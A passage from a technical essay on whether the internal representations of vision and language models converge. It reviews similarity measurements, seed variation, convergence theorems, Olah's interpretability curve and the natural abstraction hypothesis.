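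It is less clear that the disagreement concerns detail within categories. Koepke and colleagues also computed RSA separately inside each ImageNet class, and there the cross-modal score reached 77 to 85 per cent of the vision level. For the class averages, the cross-modal score was 0.79, which is 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Relative to the similarity between vision models, cross-modal similarity is thus about as high within classes as between them. The large shortfall appears only when all images are ranked together, and neither the within-class nor the between-class differences explain it alone.

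The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of how models organise information from the effect of missing information. A single captioning model wrote all the descriptions, and it may leave out the same visual details at 500 words as at 250. Averaging a language model's activations over a long text may also lose detail. The levelling-off shows that adding more words of this kind doesn't raise similarity, but it doesn't show that the captions contain everything DINOv2 represents.

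### What counts as a high score

A cross-modal score of 0.6 is hard to interpret without a reference, which is usually the similarity between two models of the same modality. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, by Herbst and colleagues, reports nearest-neighbour overlap on COCO and DOCCI of just over 0.3 for the best pairs of vision and language models, and about 0.5 for pairs of the same modality. By this measure, a realistic target for a cross-modal pair is closer to 0.5 than to 1, and the best pairs already score more than half of that target.

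The gap is much smaller in Kutlu's comparison. The vision model from another family that was most similar to DINOv2 had a CKA of 0.679 on COCO. The corrected scores of the three largest language models averaged 0.058 less, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.045 to 0.072. Because that interval includes the margin of 0.05 fixed in advance, the test neither established a gap nor ruled one out. The gap also varied widely between models, from 0.007 for Pythia-6.9B and 0.036 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.132 for the largest BLOOM model, whose low score depends partly on the choice of layer.

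| Study | Score | Cross-modal | Same modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koepke and colleagues, ImageNet | RSA | 0.55 (one pair) | 0.82 (two vision families) |
| Herbst and colleagues, COCO and DOCCI | Overlap, k = 10 | just over 0.3 | about 0.5 |
| Kutlu, COCO | Corrected CKA | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Kutlu, video | Corrected CKA | 0.47 | 0.68 |

Kutlu's results appear to conflict with those of Koepke and colleagues mostly because the two papers emphasise different scores. On COCO, Kutlu's language models reach 91 per cent of the same-modality reference, which is within the 83 to 92 per cent that Koepke and colleagues found with CKA. Koepke and colleagues found the large gap with RSA, which Kutlu didn't compute, so the results don't contradict each other. The gap also depends on the inputs. On video, Kutlu found a gap of 0.211 even after correcting for noise, although this comparison wasn't one of the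 tests Kutlu fixed in advance.

The reference score also depends on which two models of the same modality are compared. Two models from the DINOv2 family had a corrected score of about 0.9 on video, while masked autoencoders, vision models trained to fill in hidden parts of an image, scored only about 0.14 with DINOv2. Many language models are closer to DINOv2 than that, so cross-modal scores can exceed same-modality ones.

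Reference scores for language models have an additional problem. Both models usually read the same caption, so their similarity reflects its wording as well as the scene it describes. Across 120 pairs of language models on COCO, Kutlu found a median CKA of 0.574 when both read the same caption and 0.193 when they read different captions of the same image. The corrected median was 0.865. An uncorrected cross-modal score therefore looks too low when compared with a reference score from two models that read the same caption.

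The same-modality level for language also depends on the test sentences. Wu and Khosla found an average RSA of about 0.48 between language models on varied sentences, but 0.33 on sentences that all had the same grammatical form and 0.31 on lists of invented words. These values are far below the 0.94 to 0.98 that Koepke and colleagues found for detailed captions, so the level can range from about 0.3 to nearly 1, depending on the models and the text.

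### Differences between training runs

Two networks are most likely to have identical representations when they share the same design, data and objective and differ only in the random seed, the number that determines their initial weights and other chance elements of training. If even their representations differ, those of other pairs are unlikely to match perfectly.

Mehrer and colleagues trained image networks in this way for *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020) and found significant differences between their representations across several designs, training sets and distance measures. The differences were about as large as those between networks trained on images with different statistics. They came mostly from where the networks placed individual images, while the centres of the categories matched better.

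The consistency between training runs of the same network depends on the layer. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* reports that Mehrer and colleagues compared runs of AlexNet, an early image network, and measured a consistency above 0.95 out of 1 in the third layer. Consistency was lower in deeper layers. Mehrer and colleagues also found that it declined during training as the networks got better at their task. That decline happened within training runs, so it doesn't show that more capable designs have less consistent runs.

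How close similarity comes to identity depends on the measure. Kornblith and colleagues found CKA scores close to 1 between wide networks trained from different seeds. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) used a much stricter test, which looks for groups of individual units in one network that can reproduce the activity of a group in the other. It found almost no match for most layers of deep image networks. The two results are compatible because CKA does not require individual units to match.

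A third test checks whether changes to an image that don't affect one network's representation also don't affect the other's. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports that two networks trained from different random seeds can disagree on this, even when their representations of ordinary images are very similar. Agreement rose after adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. High similarity on ordinary test images may therefore not extend to unusual ones.

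Variation between runs limits comparisons between designs much as caption noise limits comparisons between modalities. Treat each run's centred table of inner products as the average table for its design plus a deviation, and suppose that the deviations of different runs are unrelated. If two runs of design A have a CKA of R_A with each other and two runs of design B have R_B, then

$$\text{CKA}(A,B) \le \sqrt{R_A R_B}.$$

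If R_A = 0.9 and R_B = 0.8, the expected similarity between a run of A and a run of B is at most 0.85, even if the two designs are identical on average. Measuring R would therefore show how much of the gap between two companies' models comes from chance.

This measurement is mostly missing for language models. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) compared five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their seed. The seventh layer of one model was closer, by CKA, to the seventh layer of the other than to the fourth or tenth layer of its own network. Changing the seed therefore had less effect than three layers of processing, but the comparison doesn't show how the seed's effect changes with capability.

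*PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten training runs at each of five model sizes, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the released runs meant to vary the initial weights vary neither those weights nor the order of the data. Comparing them would therefore not measure the effect of a new starting point. The researchers also retrained the 160-million-parameter model from its original starting weights with the original software version, but on different hardware. Traits passed between the original and the copy through training data only about as readily as between two models that start from the same weights but read the data in different orders. This result isn't a similarity score, but it suggests that even a faithful repetition of a training run may not reproduce the same model.

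*Logic Before Language* (2026) reports correlations above 0.99 between the CKA patterns of language models trained from three seeds. These patterns describe how similar each model's layers are to one another. The high correlations don't show that the models represent sentences similarly, because two models can have the same pattern, with neighbouring layers alike and distant ones different, while representing sentences quite differently.

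### Which ceilings could move

The ceiling from caption noise depends on the test, so researchers can raise it by collecting more captions per image. A forecast based on single-caption scores should allow for this. If similarity appears to level off at 0.16, using several captions per image might raise that level considerably without any change in the models.

Better descriptions can also raise the ceiling set by missing information, though the ImageNet results suggest that ordinary prose soon stops helping. Training on several modalities could do more. A language model also trained on images may infer from "a stone bridge in a village" what such bridges usually look like, and so represent the caption more like a vision model represents the photo. But the caption still leaves out the details of this particular bridge. That limit disappears only if both models receive the photo, and then the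 comparison is no longer between an image and a text description.

Training on images and text together should also be the most direct way to change how models organise what they know. Herbst and colleagues compared the image and text representations within three jointly trained systems. In Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a recent model with 8 billion parameters, the two overlapped more than in any pair of separately trained models. But CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were also trained to match images with captions, scored below the best separate pairs. Both can take in only a limited amount of text, which may have lowered their scores on the long DOCCI captions, but this doesn't explain the same result on COCO, where captions are short. Joint training can therefore raise similarity above the level that separate models reach, but so far it hasn't done so reliably.

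Changes to training might make two training runs of one design agree, whereas better captions or additional modalities would not obviously do so. Mehrer and colleagues used dropout, which switches off random units during training, to make runs more consistent, but differences remained. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) shows that, in a simplified mathematical model, two networks must have identical similarity tables if training finds the smallest weights that solve the task. Networks that start from large random weights end with different tables. Whether the ceiling for two such runs is 1 therefore depends on how close real training comes to finding the smallest weights.

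## What theories of convergence say about the limit

A theorem can show how similar the representations of future models will be if its assumptions hold for those models, whereas measurements only cover models that already exist. Several results since 2024 prove that separately trained networks end up with identical representations, but each simplifies the networks, the world or both.

### Contrastive learning and co-occurrence

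Huh and colleagues supported their hypothesis with a mathematical argument about contrastive learners, networks that learn to tell pairs of inputs that occur together from pairs picked at random. The argument has four steps:

1. The world is a sequence of discrete events. Each modality shows every event in exactly one way, and no two events look the same, so each event has its own image and its own caption.
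2. Two observations form a positive pair if their events happen close together in time. P(a, b) is the probability of drawing a and b as such a pair, and P(a) is how often a occurs overall.
3. The network uses the inner product of two vectors to estimate the log odds that a pair is positive. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c .$$

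4. Because observation is one-to-one, the images of a pier and a lighthouse co-occur exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do the captions. The image network and the text network therefore have the same inner products, apart from the constant c.

The logarithm in step 3 is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. It is zero if they co-occur as often as they would by chance, and log 8, or about 2.1, if they co-occur eight times as often as that. The constant cancels out of the distances between vectors, so any score computed from those distances reaches 1.

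Step 4 fails if observation is not one-to-one, that is, if different events can produce the same observation. Suppose ferries and canoes are equally common and both are captioned "a boat". Ferries appear with piers four times as often as chance predicts, and canoes exactly as often as chance predicts. For the image network, the pointwise mutual information with a pier is log 4 for a ferry and 0 for a canoe. The text network has one caption for both, so it has a single value, log 2.5, which is the log of the average of the two ratios. Huh and colleagues accept that their argument holds strictly only for one-to-one observation.

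Step 3 also has a condition, because a table of mutual information can have negative eigenvalues and a table of inner products cannot. Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant removes the negative eigenvalues if all pairs of different events co-occur at nearly the same rate relative to chance, and never more often than chance. The more events there are, the closer these rates must be. For a thousand equally common events that co-occur at about half the chance rate, the rates may differ by only about 0.7 per cent. Relative to chance, a lighthouse would have to appear with a sofa almost exactly as often as with a pier. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Huh and colleagues expect that a weaker one would be enough.

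Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) raise further objections in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. The co-occurrence table covers billions of items, while the vectors have at most a few thousand entries, so the vectors can reproduce the table only if it is close to low rank, and they know of no evidence that it is. Two training sets may also have different co-occurrence rates. Models such as CLIP adjust a scaling factor during training, which changes the optimum. It is also unclear how the result applies to language models, which train on a different objective.

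A small test with colours suggests that the idea can work outside its assumptions. Huh and colleagues counted how often pairs of colours appear within four pixels of each other in photographs, then arranged the colours based on the mutual information between them. The layout roughly matched human colour perception, as did the layouts from two language models' representations of 20 colour words. But the argument gives no rate of convergence, because it describes only the exact optimum, not how close a model of a given size comes to it.

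### Stochastic gradient descent in linear networks

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) instead derives identical representations from the training algorithm. It studies deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Two such networks, which may differ in depth and width, receive the same data x in different forms, Z_A x and Z_B x, where Z_A and Z_B are invertible matrices. Both learn to predict the same labels, which are a linear function of x plus random noise. Fixed invertible matrices before and after the trained layers represent the rest of a larger network. If both networks are wide enough to express the linear function, the representation in every layer of one ends up matching that in every layer of the other, up to rotation and scale.

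Minimising the loss alone would not produce this match, because almost all minima of the loss don't match. One can multiply a layer's output by any invertible matrix and have the next layer undo it. The predictions stay the same, but the relative distances between the layer's outputs change unless the matrix is a rotation or a uniform scaling.

Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights in finite steps on small random batches, does not treat these minima equally. To a first approximation it minimises

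$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2,$$

where ℓ is the loss on one example and η is proportional to the step size. Among solutions with equal loss, the second term favours those in which individual examples push the weights around least.

A network with two layers shows why this leads to a match. Let the input have two independent features of variance 1, which the network must multiply by v₁ and v₂. The form of the data stretches them by z₁ and z₂. If feature i has size a_i in the hidden layer, the second layer must multiply it by v_i/a_i, and every choice of a₁ and a₂ gives the same predictions. With equal noise in both outputs, the gradient term is proportional to

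$$2(a_1^2+a_2^2) + (z_1^2+z_2^2)\left(\frac{v_1^2}{a_1^2}+\frac{v_2^2}{a_2^2}\right).$$

Large hidden features increase the gradient of the second layer, and small ones increase that of the first. The sum is smallest when

$$a_i^2 = v_i\sqrt{(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}.$$

The stretching changes only a factor that both features share, so networks trained on differently stretched data have hidden layers that differ at most in scale.

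Under weight decay, which penalises large weights, the hidden layer by contrast still reflects how the data were stretched, because minimising the sum of squared weights gives a_i² = v_i z_i. If v₁ = v₂ = 1 and the two networks' data differ only in that one set is stretched along the first feature, the CKA between their hidden layers is 0.86 for a stretch of 4 and 0.999 for a stretch of 1.1. These values assume weight decay without the gradient term, as in Ziyin and Chuang's analysis. When both are present, the result presumably lies in between.

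Ziyin and Chuang list six ways in which the match breaks down:

| Departure | Why the networks no longer match |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | the hidden layers depend on the form of the data |
| Infinitely small training steps | the gradient term vanishes, and differences between the initial weights persist |
| Transformed labels | the hidden layers depend on the form of the outputs |
| Stopping at a saddle point or local minimum | the network has learned only part of the function |
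| Features that only one network receives | the labels depend on information the other network lacks |
| A matching solution where the loss curves too sharply | training in finite steps cannot settle there |

The proof also requires the prediction error to be independent of the input, according to a footnote. Several departures from the proof's assumptions are normal in practice. Developers routinely use weight decay, and vision and language models learn to predict different things from inputs that only partly overlap.

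Bangachev and colleagues also object that a network whose layers all match is equivalent to a network with one layer. The layers of real networks do not all match. If they did, CKA could not have paired corresponding layers so reliably in the test by Kornblith and colleagues.

The theorem also can't explain why similarity rises with capability. Once networks are wide enough, it predicts a perfect match at any size, so small networks should match as well as large ones. It also doesn't provide a rate of convergence.

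### Why the same function can have different representations

The 2025 paper *An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* derives convergence from the amount of data. In Bayesian learning, one starts with a probability for each possible setting of the parameters and updates it with every example. After n examples, the expected log odds between two settings θ₁ and θ₂ are

$$\log\frac{p(\theta_1\mid \text{data})}{p(\theta_2\mid \text{data})} \approx n\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(p^*\Vert p_{\theta_2}) - \mathrm{KL}(p^*\Vert p_{\theta_1})\big] + \text{constant},$$

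where KL measures how far a setting's predictions are from the true distribution p*. If θ₁ is better by 0.01 per example and the two start out equally likely, the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to 1 after 1,000 examples and nearly 500 million to 1 after 2,000. With enough data, almost all the probability lies on the settings that predict best. Models flexible enough to represent the true distribution must then learn the same function, and the paper concludes that their representations match.

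The paper also proves a "disunion theorem", which states that models that differ in how well they can approximate the data learn distinct representations, and that the separation between them grows exponentially with the amount of data. More data would therefore make two very capable models more alike but separate a capable model from a weak one.

Convergence theories are weak where they infer that models with the same function have similar representations. Parameter settings that make the same predictions fit the data equally well, even if their internal activations differ, so more data cannot distinguish between them. Researchers call a representation identifiable if the function determines it, except for harmless changes such as rotation.

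Balestriero and LeCun show that next-token prediction does not determine representations this closely. A language model scores each possible next token by the inner product of the context's vector h and the token's output vector w. For any invertible matrix G, replacing every h with Gh and every w with G⁻ᵀw leaves these scores unchanged. Even perfect training therefore determines the context vectors at best up to an invertible linear map.

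Such a map can change which inputs are neighbours. Suppose three contexts have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The first context's nearest neighbour is the second, at a distance of 1. Multiplying the first coordinate of every context vector by ten and dividing the first coordinate of every output vector by ten leaves the model's predictions unchanged. But the second context is now 10 away from the first, while the third is still 2 away, so the third becomes the nearest neighbour.

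Perfect prediction therefore guarantees a match only on scores that no invertible linear map can change. Kornblith and colleagues proved that those scores can't distinguish between wide networks. Two language models can make identical predictions and still score below 1 on overlap, CKA and RSA. The guarantee also covers only the last vector before the output, whereas the 2024 trend was measured on whichever layers matched best. In practice, initial weights, weight decay and the training algorithm favour some representations over others, but posterior concentration alone does not show that they favour the same one in every model.

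### Perfect predictors of different languages

Perfect models can also differ because they need different information. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, studied artificial languages whose sentences are generated from a tree of symbols, with abstract content at the top and words at the bottom. Two languages shared the rules for the upper levels, but each had its own vocabulary and its own rules for the lower levels. The best possible next-word predictor for such languages is known. It infers the hidden symbols by working up the tree from the words, then works back down to predict the next word.

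Doshi and colleagues designed a theoretical network whose successive layers hold the steps of this calculation and compared it with transformers trained on the same data. In both, the representations of translated sentences were most similar in the middle layers, where the networks represent the shared content. The more levels the languages had of their own, the lower the similarity was. The pattern also appeared between two networks that had each learned only one language.

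Even in the middle layers, the match was not perfect, because the network still needs details of its own language to predict the next word. Networks with less training data learn only the lower-level rules, so in this theory similarity rises as networks learn the shared levels, but their representations do not become identical. The exact ceiling depends on how the theoretical network encodes its intermediate results. Optimal prediction does not require that encoding, but it is plausible because the theory roughly agrees with trained transformers.

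### Joint-embedding models

In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun proved a convergence theorem for joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. A JEPA learns to give similar vectors to both members of a positive pair, such as two captions of one photograph. Training also spreads the vectors out so that they don't all become the same. In the version with the strongest guarantees, training forces the k entries of the vectors to be uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

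The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, observations that correspond one-to-one with those states, and positive pairs that link the same states equally often in every modality. The best JEPA represents each state by its values in the k patterns that vary most smoothly across the graph of these links. These patterns are the leading eigenvectors of the graph's normalised link table K. If the k-th eigenvalue exceeds the next one by a gap δ > 0, image and text networks that reach this solution have the same representation, up to rotation.

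If the two modalities link the states differently, their representations may differ. As a share of the largest possible distance between them, after the best rotation, the difference is at most

$$\frac{2\,\lVert K_1 - K_2\rVert}{\delta},$$

where the bars denote the largest absolute eigenvalue. A mismatch of a tenth of the gap lowers the match by at most 20 per cent on this scale. Once the mismatch reaches half the gap, this version of the bound allows any result.

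Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects that the most natural positive pairs leave no gap between eigenvalues. If both members of each pair show the same state, no links run between different states, so all eigenvalues equal 1 and every way of spreading out the states is optimal. For example, suppose a world contains a cat, a dog and a car, and networks represent them in one dimension (k = 1). One network can place them at 1.22, −1.22 and 0, and another at 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Both satisfy the constraints with no prediction error, although the first puts the cat and the dog at opposite ends and the second puts them in the same place. The correlation between the two sets of positions is zero.

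The theorem still holds when positive pairs link different but related states, so the objection does not refute it. But the theorem's assumptions are in tension with the experiments. Real captions do not match scenes one-to-one. Two beach scenes may share the caption "a dog on the beach", which links them and can create a gap. But these links depend on how people write captions, and photographs may not produce the same ones. The conditions that make each network's solution unique may therefore also make the two solutions different. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets the theorem's assumptions exactly.

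Another of their results, which Li accepts, doesn't require a gap. Any part of a representation that reflects one modality's incidental details, such as a caption's wording, can't match the other modality, so the mismatch can't fall below a certain minimum. They calculated this minimum for text networks trained on Flickr captions and compared with DINOv2. They used 32 directions, for which the largest possible mismatch is 64.

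| Text network | Share explained by the scene | Minimum mismatch | Measured mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA, pairs of different captions | 0.80 | 12.6 | 33.5 |
| JEPA, pairs of parts of one caption | 0.66 | 22.1 | 39.4 |
| Next-token prediction | 0.61 | 25.1 | 40.3 |

Caption wording accounts for the order of the three networks but not for most of the first one's mismatch. Li also points out that the minimum is zero when the scene explains everything, but two such networks can still differ completely.

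The theorem does not include a rate, but Balestriero and LeCun separately fitted a scaling law to how often an image's closest match after rotation was its own caption. The law, fitted to runs with up to 80 million samples, predicted 85 new runs with up to 133 million about as accurately as repeating a run would. At 320 million samples, it predicted 0.455 for networks trained only on pairs of different texts, but the result was 0.418. The shortfall could be an early sign of saturation, or it could come from showing the network the same images 31 times. Balestriero and LeCun stress that the law is an empirical summary and does not follow from their theory.

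### Noise and sample size

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, do derive a rate. They consider two linear networks with one hidden layer, each trained on its own random sample from the same source. The labels are a linear function of d input features plus noise. Let α be the number of training samples divided by d, and R the signal-to-noise ratio. The correlation between the two learned representations is then

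$$\rho = \frac{R}{R + 1/(\alpha-1)} \;\; (\alpha>1), \qquad \rho = \frac{\alpha R}{R + 1/(1-\alpha)} \;\; (\alpha<1).$$

The hidden layer effectively has one dimension, so linear CKA equals ρ². The table shows ρ for two noise levels.

| Samples per feature, α | ρ for R = 1 | ρ for R = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
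| 100 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Similarity drops to zero at α = 1, where the network can only just fit all its training data, including the noise. For α > 1, the gap between similarity and its maximum of 1 is 1/(1 + R(α − 1)), so with plenty of data the gap shrinks about tenfold for every tenfold increase in samples. This is close to a saturating power law with a ceiling of 1 and an exponent of 1.

The derivation assumes small initial weights and samples whose features vary along the same directions. In simulations, Umar and Laio found similar behaviour in nonlinear networks and on real image-classification data, with a minimum near the same kind of threshold. They also found that better performance does not necessarily mean greater similarity. In the linear model with R = 1, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 increases ρ from 0.05 to 0.17, but the error on new data, calculated with the standard formula,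 also grows by about half.

Bangachev and colleagues include noise in a more general description of representations, though they do not derive it from training. In their model, each object has a short list of attributes that is the same for every network. A bridge might be made of steel, cross water and attract tourists. The network's vector for the object is a weighted sum of one direction per attribute, plus noise:

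$$f(X) = A\,(Z(X)\odot M(X)) + \eta .$$

Z marks which attributes X has, and M contains their weights. The symbol ⊙ multiplies Z and M entry by entry, and the columns of A are the attribute directions. Only Z is the same in every network. If the directions are nearly at right angles and the noise is small, objects that share many attributes must have a high inner product, and objects with a high inner product must share some attributes.

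Even without noise, networks in this model converge only to a rough agreement on neighbours. Suppose that each object has ten attributes and that the weights can vary by 20 per cent either way. An object that shares six attributes with the bridge can then have an inner product of 0.67 with it, while one that shares seven has only 0.63. Another network with different weights can reverse the order. Distances are even less constrained, which fits the finding by Gröger and colleagues that models agree more on neighbours than on distances. For their representations to be identical, the networks would also have to agree on the weights.

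To study the noise, Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words. Overlap was higher for more frequent words and fell roughly linearly with 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency. The trend remained when they used only words of one grammatical type or only words that form a single token. The random error in an average of n samples shrinks in the same way, as 1/√n, so the result suggests that models disagree about rare words partly because they have seen too few examples. It is also compatible with the faster rate that Umar and Laio derived, because a correlation depends on the squared error, which shrinks as 1/n.

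### What the theorems license

Together, the theorems show that different networks can end up with identical representations, but today's training methods don't guarantee this. It happens when the networks receive equivalent information, learn the same task and are trained by a procedure that selects one representation among the many that work equally well. Two language models come closer to meeting these conditions than a language model and a vision model do, but next-token prediction alone doesn't select a single representation.

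When a theorem's assumptions nearly hold, its conclusion often nearly holds too, but not always. Under weight decay, stretching the data slightly lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.999, and slightly different pairs have little effect on a JEPA with a large gap. Without a gap, however, two perfectly trained networks can have nothing in common.

Only Umar and Laio's formula gives a rate that could be compared with measurements, and it relates similarity to the amount of data rather than to capability. Using it would require values for the noise and the effective number of features, which nobody has measured for large models. If the formula applied directly, similarity would rise quickly. With R = 1, ρ goes from 0.5 to 0.99 as the data grow fiftyfold. A slower measured rise would not contradict the formula, because models learn about common things long before rare ones. If similarity rises quickly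 for each word or object but starts rising later for rare ones, the average can rise slowly over many orders of magnitude of data. The shape of that average curve then depends on how many rare things the test contains.

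## How similarity could fall in more capable systems

In Umar and Laio's formula, similarity falls to zero at one point as the amount of training data grows, then rises towards 1. Similarity can therefore fall temporarily even in a theory where representations eventually become identical.

A fall in similarity scores among stronger models could mean three things. The models might be growing less similar to one another, which would contradict the Platonic representation hypothesis. They might be staying similar to one another but growing less similar to people, which would be compatible with the hypothesis. Or the test might no longer suit the models, so that scores fall although the models' representations have hardly changed.

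### Olah's curve

The best-known forecast of a reversal concerns how well people can understand models. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). At the time, Olah led a team at OpenAI that worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. He liked to draw a curve showing how a model's interpretability changes with its strength.

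The interpretability curve starts high, because people can read a very simple model such as a linear regression directly from its coefficients. It then dips because somewhat larger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. The curve rises again as models get stronger and their concepts become clearer. Olah had found, for example, that the image network InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. The rise continues to about human level. Olah expected the curve to fall beyond that point, as models move to "still crisp but now quite alien concepts".

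Hubinger warns that the post is an interpretation and may not match what Olah believes, but Olah called it a "pretty accurate description of my present views" in a comment. The final fall was a conjecture, and even the rise before it had little support. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post a year later, objected that image classifiers only appear to use human-like concepts, since nobody had worked out how the networks construct them.

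The curve also doesn't show a similarity score. People can sometimes learn an unfamiliar concept, and a model can store a familiar one in a form that nobody can read. When a reader asked where the Go program AlphaGo Zero would lie on the curve, Olah could only speculate, but thought it must have abstractions that human players lack. Olah hoped people could understand them with effort, and expected the falling part of the curve to consist of abstractions that are very useful once learned but take more and more work to learn.

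Nor does the curve predict how similar two models will be to each other. Some geometry shows how far the two questions are independent. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centred tables of inner products. If two models each score r against the same table of human similarity judgements, the angle between the models is at most twice the angle between either model and the humans, so

$$\text{CKA}(A,B) \ge 2r^2 - 1 .$$

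If each model has a score of r = 0.9 with people, the two models must score at least 0.62 with each other. If r is below about 0.71, their representations could be anything from identical to unrelated. Two models with identical representations must have the same score with people, but that score can be high or low. Models could therefore converge completely while becoming less similar to people.

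Hubinger doubts that the final fall would be real, calling it "just an artifact of using a human overseer". If AI systems helped the overseer, interpretability might keep rising or level off at a high value. This argument works for Olah's vertical axis, which depends on what the overseer can follow, but less well for a similarity score based on human judgements. Help from AI systems might let someone understand an alien concept, but unaided people would still disagree with the model about which things are alike, so the score would still fall.

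### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The main argument against a fall is that the environment determines which concepts are useful. The researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis and sets it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Most details of a physical system have no predictable effect on anything far away. If balls bounce around in a box, small uncertainties grow until nobody can predict the individual positions and speeds. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same.
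2. A short summary therefore contains nearly everything that matters at a distance. To predict how a gearbox will behave, one needs the angle of each gear, not the motion of its atoms.
3. Systems with limited capacity do better if they use such summaries than if they track every detail.
4. The summaries depend on the environment and not on the learner, so different learners should find roughly the same ones. Human concepts such as "tree" are among them.

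If this is right, more capable systems should find the same summaries more reliably, and their representations should become more similar to each other's and to people's. Wentworth treats it as an empirical question whether the world has short summaries and whether people use them. Whether many kinds of learner converge on them is a more mathematical question, and in 2021 Wentworth was not yet sure what the theorems should state.

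The third step could fail for very capable systems. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth, the hypothesis's main advocate, points out that a simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict the forest perfectly without any simple representation of a tree. Real systems need the concept of a tree because they can't handle that much information, and Wentworth expected this to remain true for the foreseeable future. In the comments on *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Implications and Evidence* (2021), Wentworth added that AI systems may use concepts that people don't yet have but could learn, at least until the hardware is so large that some abstractions no longer fit in a human brain. On this view, similarity to people could eventually fall.

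The hypothesis is also weaker than it first appears. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separates several claims that people often treat as one. One is that most systems learn subsets of the same abstractions, which can differ between systems. If one system tracked a gear's speed and another its temperature, their representations of gears could be unrelated even though both used natural abstractions. Another claim is that the abstractions are roughly discrete, so that systems track speed or temperature rather than an arbitrary mixture of the two. Chan, Lang and Jenner found no theorem showing this, or showing that training leads different systems to the same abstractions.

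Some of their other objections concern the definitions. Wentworth's formal versions treat an abstraction as information recoverable from many parts of a system, but the result depends on how we divide the system up. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a point. If we describe them by their two positions, each one reveals the side, so the side counts as an abstraction. Physicists also describe such pairs by their midpoint and the distance between them. Only the midpoint then reveals the side, so the side no longer counts as an abstraction. The observer's distance causes a similar difficulty. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but is a lost detail from another galaxy, so which summaries are natural depends on what the system has to predict.

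People in different cultures also form different concepts, although their brains are far more alike than a brain and a neural network. *Implications and Evidence* gives the example of Polynesian sailors, whose navigation concepts modern sailors would struggle to follow. It also reports a possible answer from John Maxwell, who distinguishes between a single correct set of abstractions and a limited pool of useful ones from which different learners choose. Cultural differences are evidence against a single correct set but are compatible with a limited pool. But if learners choose from a pool, two strong models could choose different abstractions, and their similarity scores would depend on how much their tasks and data had in common.

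### Concepts that translate but don't look alike

Wentworth and a co-author later proved a theorem about when one system's concepts are available to another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. These could be the molecules in two distant parts of a gas. Each agent explains the observations by a hidden variable, Λ_A or Λ_B, that accounts for everything they have in common, so that they are independent once one knows it. Suppose one can also work out Λ_A from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Temperature is an example, because it is the same in both parts and the molecules are otherwise independent. Then

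$$\Lambda_A = g(\Lambda_B)$$

for some function g, whatever hidden variable the second agent uses. Λ_A belongs to what the two observations share, and everything they share has to pass through Λ_B. No weaker condition gives the same guarantee. The second agent could use X₁ itself as its hidden variable, or X₂, so one must be able to compute Λ_A from either. If the conditions hold approximately, so does the conclusion.

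The theorem guarantees translation but not similarity. Suppose the second agent's hidden variable is the position and speed of every molecule in one part of the gas. One can compute the temperature from this variable, but temperature hardly affects which of its states lie close together. The agents' similarity score could therefore be near zero even though one agent's concept is fully present in the other. Chan, Lang and Jenner had raised a related problem in 2023. Information theory ignores how a system encodes information, so it counts two variables as equivalent even if translating between them is too hard for any computer, as with a good cipher. Representational similarity, however, depends on how the information is encoded.

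The natural abstraction hypothesis could therefore be true even if the similarity score falls. The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions. A model that predicts the world much better than people do meets this condition only on matters where people already predict equally well.

### Better concepts

Science has repeatedly replaced its concepts with better ones, and stronger AI systems might likewise replace human concepts. Del Rivo's essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives several reasons to expect this. There may be many workable ways to divide up the world, and people may have chosen theirs because of their particular needs and brains. Other concepts may be more useful than human ones for a given task. The basic structure of reality may also be very different from how people picture it, in which case a learner would move away from human concepts as its model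 of the world improved.

These reasons have different implications for how similar models will be to one another, which Del Rivo doesn't explore. If models move away from human concepts because they are learning the true structure of reality, they should all move in the same direction, and could become more similar to one another as they become less similar to people. If they move away because reality permits many equally good sets of concepts, they could also become less similar to one another.

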